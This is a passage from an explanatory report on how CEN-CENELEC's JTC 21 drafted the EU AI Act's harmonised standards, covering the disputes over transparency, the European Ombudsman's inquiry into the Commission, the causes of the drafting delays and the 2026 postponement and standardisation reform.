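The Commission does not regard a strong industry presence as a fault. It told the Ombudsman that translating legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. Both points are true and explain why companies should take part, but neither establishes how many seats companies should have or why the public should not know who employs the people who fill them.

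### The rules on names and minutes

CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct bars participants from revealing who else attended a meeting only when they use information that is not in the official minutes, and they may name others who have agreed to it. The ban is therefore narrower than Corporate Europe Observatory's quotation of it suggests. In practice this helps outsiders very little, because they cannot read the minutes either. One participant from a non-profit thought the rules barred them from even discussing who was on the committee.

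In January 2025 the Commission cited personal data protection and copyright as the reasons for withholding minutes and participant lists. It added that anyone interested can gain access by registering with a national body and asking to take part. But participants are bound by the same rules, so they can read the documents but are not free to pass them on.

On 12 May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory also used the EU's law on access to documents to ask the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission replied on 28 August that its digital department did not receive agendas and minutes directly, and that it neither held nor had access to documents showing the experts' affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked for a review of this reply but did not.

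The Commission treats the minutes as documents that only CEN and CENELEC hold, which is hard to reconcile with how the platform works. In January it had said that the minutes, with the names of those present, go onto the platform after each meeting. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said that five officials in the unit responsible for the AI Act's standards, and a few colleagues elsewhere, can log in to JTC 21's folders, so some of its staff can apparently read the minutes.

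The Commission also argued that it would have to refuse access to preparatory documents in any case, because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. This is plausible for a draft, since CEN and CENELEC make money from selling finished standards, but much less convincing for a list of employers, which can't substitute for a standard.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025. The Ombudsman has no authority over private standards bodies, so the complaint had to be about whether the Commission ensured that the drafting process was open and accountable.

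The group wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on policy and proposed laws. Experts' affiliations, meeting minutes and working documents would become public, consultants would have to declare their clients, and the Commission would do more to balance the interests represented.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. She wrote in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Commission had not yet fully addressed the group's concerns and that its claim not to be responsible for the process seemed "difficult to reconcile with recent case law". She asked 13 questions, including how many members of JTC 21 represented industry, consultancies, public authorities, civil society and academia. She also asked to inspect several documents, including a list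 of the members' names and affiliations.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, four weeks after the date the Ombudsman had set. It had no official statistics on membership and cited the questionnaire. It also objected that Corporate Europe Observatory had left out a later part of its January 2025 answer, which said that the Commission could review finished standards and decide whether to endorse them. But the Commission's own account of that answer was also incomplete. It now described the statement as being about technical content, whereas the original had also disclaimed responsibility for "the way in which they produce it", which was the subject of the complaint.

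The reply was stronger on the substance of the standards. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts against the checklist that the Commission will use for the final assessment. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, with the structure and scope of the standards, and with how they fitted together.

The Commission rejected applying expert-group rules. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission argued that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good argument against copying the conflict rule, but it doesn't apply to the demand to publish affiliations, which would exclude nobody. The Commission's only response to that demand was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

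Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wrote to the Commission again on 30 April 2026. She thanked it for a detailed response that had clarified its monitoring, its officials' role in JTC 21 and the efforts to make the process inclusive. She considered the question of transparency still open and asked for her inquiry team to meet Commission staff before 16 June. She wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards organisations during drafting, and how it would handle requests for documents about the process.

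The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. According to the official case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews the standards' substance before approving them. She also noted that the Commission was working to increase civil society's participation.

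The Ombudsman was less satisfied with transparency. She stressed its importance for measures that will play a key role in implementing EU law, encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), which put transparency first.

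The decision spared the Commission formal criticism and gave Corporate Europe Observatory official support for the view that the process should be more open. It does not settle whether industry dominates JTC 21, because Anjinho ruled only on the Commission's conduct.

The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, which maintains that the standards organisations are responsible for their own internal rules. But the Commission has some leverage because it writes the standardisation requests and helps to fund CEN and CENELEC. In a future request, it could, for example, ask them to publish the share of experts from each type of employer, which would reveal no names and would replace both existing counts. CEN and CENELEC could refuse the request, but they would then have to turn down the work as well.

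## Why the standards were late and what was done about it

The Commission cited the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The original deadline for the whole set had passed about eighteen months earlier.

### Two missed deadlines

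The first four deadlines and dates below come from slides that JTC 21's secretariat prepared for the Council of the EU in September 2025, except the review of the drafts, which the European Commission described to the Ombudsman.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission sends its first request, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts |
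| June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request and moves the deadline to August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures, and the first main draft goes to enquiry |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18286, and the EU postpones the high-risk obligations |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 and proposes a reform of standardisation |

The committee had 23 months to meet the first deadline, but during the first 14 the EU had not yet published the law that the standards were meant to support.

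The second deadline fell in the month the high-risk obligations were due to begin, which left the Commission no time to assess the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286 on 30 July 2026, and the citation followed two and a half months later. Providers would therefore have started without cited standards even if the committee had delivered everything on time. The secretariat did not expect the committee to do so. Three months after the Commission set the new date, the secretariat's slides projected delivery of the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

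The February 2025 review came only two months before the first deadline. Officials found faults in the drafts' detail, scope and structure that needed more than minor edits. They used the criteria for the final assessment, which drafts in that state would probably have failed. The European Commission says the review helped the committee's experts by clarifying what the Commission expected, which suggests that the experts had been unsure before.

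Some of the problems persisted into late 2025, when the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft and listed what had to improve before the draft could support a presumption of conformity. The drafting team responded with what ETUC called a "comprehensive redrafting exercise".

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The committee's best-documented disagreement was over whether it needed to write a quality management standard. ISO and IEC had published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and US technology companies reportedly pushed for it. They had a reasonable argument, because building on international standards is preferred in European standardisation, as the European Commission notes in its guidance.

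The trouble was the meaning of "risk", which ISO's management standards treat as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Suppose a company sells recruitment software that wrongly rejects older applicants. Under the ISO approach, the company asks how far the fault threatens its own aims, for example through lawsuits or lost customers, and could decide that the threat is tolerable. Under the AI Act, the risk is the harm to the applicants, even if it never costs the company anything. ISO/IEC 42001 does also tell organisations to assess how their AI affects people, but they then consider the results within the same assessment of organisational risk.

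The two texts also have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation run its AI activities responsibly by its own criteria. Article 17 of the Act requires a provider to have a system that ensures its products comply with the law, and the Commission's request includes monitoring those products after they go on sale.

In May 2024 the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, pointed out gaps between the international standard and the Act's final wording, according to Smith. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17, citing "foundational differences" over risk. JTC 21 then had to produce its own text, which Working Group 2 agreed in October 2025, 17 months after the AI Office pointed out the gaps.

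These dates suggest that the work could have lost more than a year, but not all of that time went to argument. Someone had to write a replacement after the Commission ruled out the international text. The Commission could not have ruled much earlier, because the Act's final wording was still new in the spring of 2024.

The dispute also explains less of the overall delay than it seems to. The standard it held up was the first of the main ones to reach enquiry, publication and citation. The dispute could have slowed the others only by occupying people in Working Group 2, which also drafts the standards on risk management and conformity assessment.

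In a separate process, CEN and CENELEC later put ISO/IEC 42001 out for enquiry from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026, with a view to adopting it unchanged as a European standard. Companies may then find two European standards on overlapping subjects, of which only EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity under the Act.

### Explanations for the delay

At the committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission representatives attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, ETUC reported. The plenary drew about 200 participants, but the secretariat had told the Council of the EU that many of the experts who joined the committee were new to drafting standards, so a large membership did not guarantee enough people to write them. In December 2025 the group working on datasets was still appealing for contributions.

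The committee also spread its experts across many documents. Luxembourg's official overview, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), reported that JTC 21 had 35 documents in development in July 2026. Some of these, such as guidance on training organisations in AI ethics, go beyond what the Commission ordered.

The standards were also late because the subject was difficult, and the order in which the drafts progressed supports this. In December 2025, two and a half years after the first request, the committee was still waiting for working drafts of the standards on bias and datasets, where technical choices come closest to decisions about equal treatment. But the standards on cybersecurity and computer vision, which raise fewer questions about equal treatment, were also far from finished. Fundamental rights made the work harder, but so did the fact that nobody had written standards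 like these before, as the secretariat pointed out.

The timetable probably explains more of the delay than either. A European standard takes six years on average, according to a Commission figure reported in The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). EN 18286 took about three years and five months from the first request to citation. The comparison is rough because the average may count from a different starting point, but EN 18286 was quick by the system's usual pace. The Commission had allowed less than two years, which was shorter than even the lowest estimate experts gave the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2023.

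Reaching consensus also took time. In late 2025, Working Group 2 was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its risk management draft. The secretariat told the Council that building consensus and including "various stakeholder views" was crucial to quality "but does take time".

That remark is the closest these official accounts come to attributing the delay to wider participation. The secretariat did not single out consumer groups or unions, and the newcomers it mentioned could just as well have been company employees. The Commission instead cited a lack of expertise, which implies that the committee needed more participants with the right skills.

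Some interviewees alleged that large firms slowed the work deliberately, but this explanation has the weakest support. Companies that dislike the Act gained from the delay, because the EU later postponed their obligations, but this does not show that they planned it. A simpler explanation for the push for ISO/IEC 42001 is that the companies wanted a text that suited them, and the work would have finished sooner if the committee had accepted it. Late standards also hurt providers, who must prepare for the law without knowing what will count as compliance. Neither the Commission nor the secretariat listed deliberate obstruction among the causes.

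### Speeding up the drafting

The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the committees, intervened twice in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September, according to ETUC, they stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the working groups had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards.

Two weeks later the boards adopted the shortcut, which lets a draft go straight from a positive enquiry to publication. They also asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of already active experts to finalise texts.

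Annex III organisations cannot vote, but skipping the formal vote still takes away their second chance to comment. CEN-CENELEC (2026) explained to committee officers that these organisations can comment during the formal vote as well as at the enquiry. A small group of experienced people will usually finish a text faster than a large meeting, but limiting membership to those already active favours organisations that could afford to attend from the start. ANEC, which has experts in every working group, is better placed than a charity that joined last year.

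The calendar presented in Copenhagen also set strict time limits for resolving comments. The secretariat shortened administrative processing and asked national bodies to send better comments that reflected a national consensus. The Commission promised to assess every requested standard before its enquiry instead of waiting for the finished text. This should prevent late rejections, which the Commission says were common when it relied on outside consultants. However, the public will now comment on drafts the Commission has already examined, so there may be less willingness to make large changes.

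To finish the risk management standard sooner, Working Group 2 set aside contributions for a catalogue of AI risks and planned to return to them in 2026. Luxembourg's July list includes a planned technical report with a checklist for AI risk management, which may come from those contributions. But a technical report sets no requirements, so a provider could ignore it and still claim the presumption of conformity.

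The Commission has also given CEN and CENELEC several grants for the AI standards, according to its guidance. Such grants can pay for outside experts where technical skills or inclusiveness are insufficient. StandICT, the programme that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted civil society to use more, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 experts across digital technology, or roughly €8,000 each. Its next funding call will focus on AI and harmonised standards.

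The Commission welcomed the boards' decisions, unlike the working group experts who objected to the shortcut. But the feared loss did not happen with the first standard, EN 18286, which went through a formal vote. The vote closed in June 2026, more than four months after the enquiry. ANEC was content with the outcome. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), a notice on ANEC's part in the work, presents the standard as a gain for consumers, with "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". It credits ANEC's experts with contributing from the beginning and pressing for clear requirements.

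The other standards are a better test of the measures, and they moved more slowly than planned. The table compares their status reported in ETUC's December 2025 newsletter with their latest recorded status.

| Standard | December 2025 | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | In enquiry | Cited, October 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft due in mid-December | In development, July 2026 |
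| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229) | Enquiry expected in January 2026 | Split into three parts, all in development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (then part of prEN 18229) | Enquiry expected in February 2026 | No longer among the parts of prEN 18229, July 2026 |
| Computer vision (prEN 18281) | Working draft out for comment | In development, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Being redrafted | In development, July 2026 |
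| Bias (prEN 18283) | Awaiting a working draft | In development, July 2026 |
| Datasets (prEN 18284) | Awaiting a working draft | In development, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | Enquiry expected by February 2026 | In development, July 2026 |

"In development" covers everything from an early draft to a text awaiting a vote, so some of these standards may be close to completion, but none was ready a month before the second deadline. EN 18286, whose citation the Commission announced on 19 October, was the first harmonised standard for the Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A provider that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity for quality management but not for risk management, human oversight or its treatment of bias.

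### Postponing the law

On 19 November 2025, while the committee was meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support tools. The date on which people gained the law's protection would then have depended partly on the progress of a private committee, and companies that wanted the rules to start later would have had more to gain from delays there. The inclusiveness newsletter said the Commission's package would probably not affect JTC 21's work much.

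The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets fixed dates. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the main high-risk obligations were due to apply. It moved them from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

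Missing standards were one of two official reasons for the postponement. The other was delays in setting up national governance and conformity assessment. According to the Regulation's second recital, the two together had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Finished standards alone would therefore not have removed the case for postponement, because some countries would still have lacked the authorities and assessors that the Act relies on.

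The recital bases its case for delay on the cost of complying without standards. Compliance would still have been possible, but each provider would have had to work out for itself what an "appropriate" measure was, which would have been hardest for small firms without legal departments. The delay means that people such as job applicants must wait another sixteen months for the Act's safeguards against biased recruitment systems, although existing discrimination law still protects them. The Regulation describes its changes as preserving the level of protection. That is true of the requirements themselves, but people have less protection until those requirements apply.

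The postponement also weakens the case for skipping formal votes. CEN and CENELEC adopted that measure when providers were expected to comply from August 2026. The first obligations are now due in December 2027, which leaves more time to answer comments on the standards that matter most to consumers and workers, especially the one on bias.

But the Regulation has also given the standards bodies more work. It calls on the Commission to request further standards, "without undue delay", for companies that must satisfy both the AI Act and other product laws. These are to build on the harmonised standards for each law, though most of those for the AI Act do not exist yet. The Regulation also extends a simplified way of meeting the quality management duty from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones, so some companies that might have used EN 18286 will have an easier option.

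### The October 2026 reform proposal

The Commission proposed a wider reform of European standardisation on 6 October 2026. It wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times. The Commission would set clearer deadlines in its requests and clarify when a lack of full standards allows it to adopt common specifications. Companies could use interim outputs to support claims of conformity, and organisations other than the recognised European ones could contribute for urgent or highly specialised needs.

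The committee missed two clear deadlines, so clearer ones would not have solved the AI Act's problem. Interim outputs might have helped more by letting providers use the finished parts of a standard while the rest remained in dispute. But they carry a risk for groups that depend on comments to influence the text, because it is harder to change once companies rely on it.

The proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure that small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities can take part. Including the national bodies is important because they hold the votes, and civil society is barely present in the mirror committees that publish their membership. The proposal would also add transparency and accountability requirements. To meet Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint, these would have to cover the names of experts' employers. The proposal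 would also write the Court's ruling on free access into law, with online repositories for standards developed under EU law.

The proposal partly meets the requests ANEC and BEUC made in 2024. It offers, in some form, the stronger national participation and greater openness they wanted. They also asked for a board that would examine each draft for undue influence. The nearest equivalent is a new Expert Centre on European Standardisation, whose stated tasks are strategic steering and coordination. Wider use of specifications from outside organisations could work against consumer groups. These groups already struggle to follow texts that originate at ISO and IEC, and they could have the same difficulty with other organisations' specifications unless the conditions for using them include a right to take part.

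The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal. They took almost eight months to adopt Regulation 2026/1744, even with a fixed deadline. At that pace, the reform would become law around the end of May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk obligations apply. JTC 21 will therefore probably write most of the remaining AI standards under the current rules.
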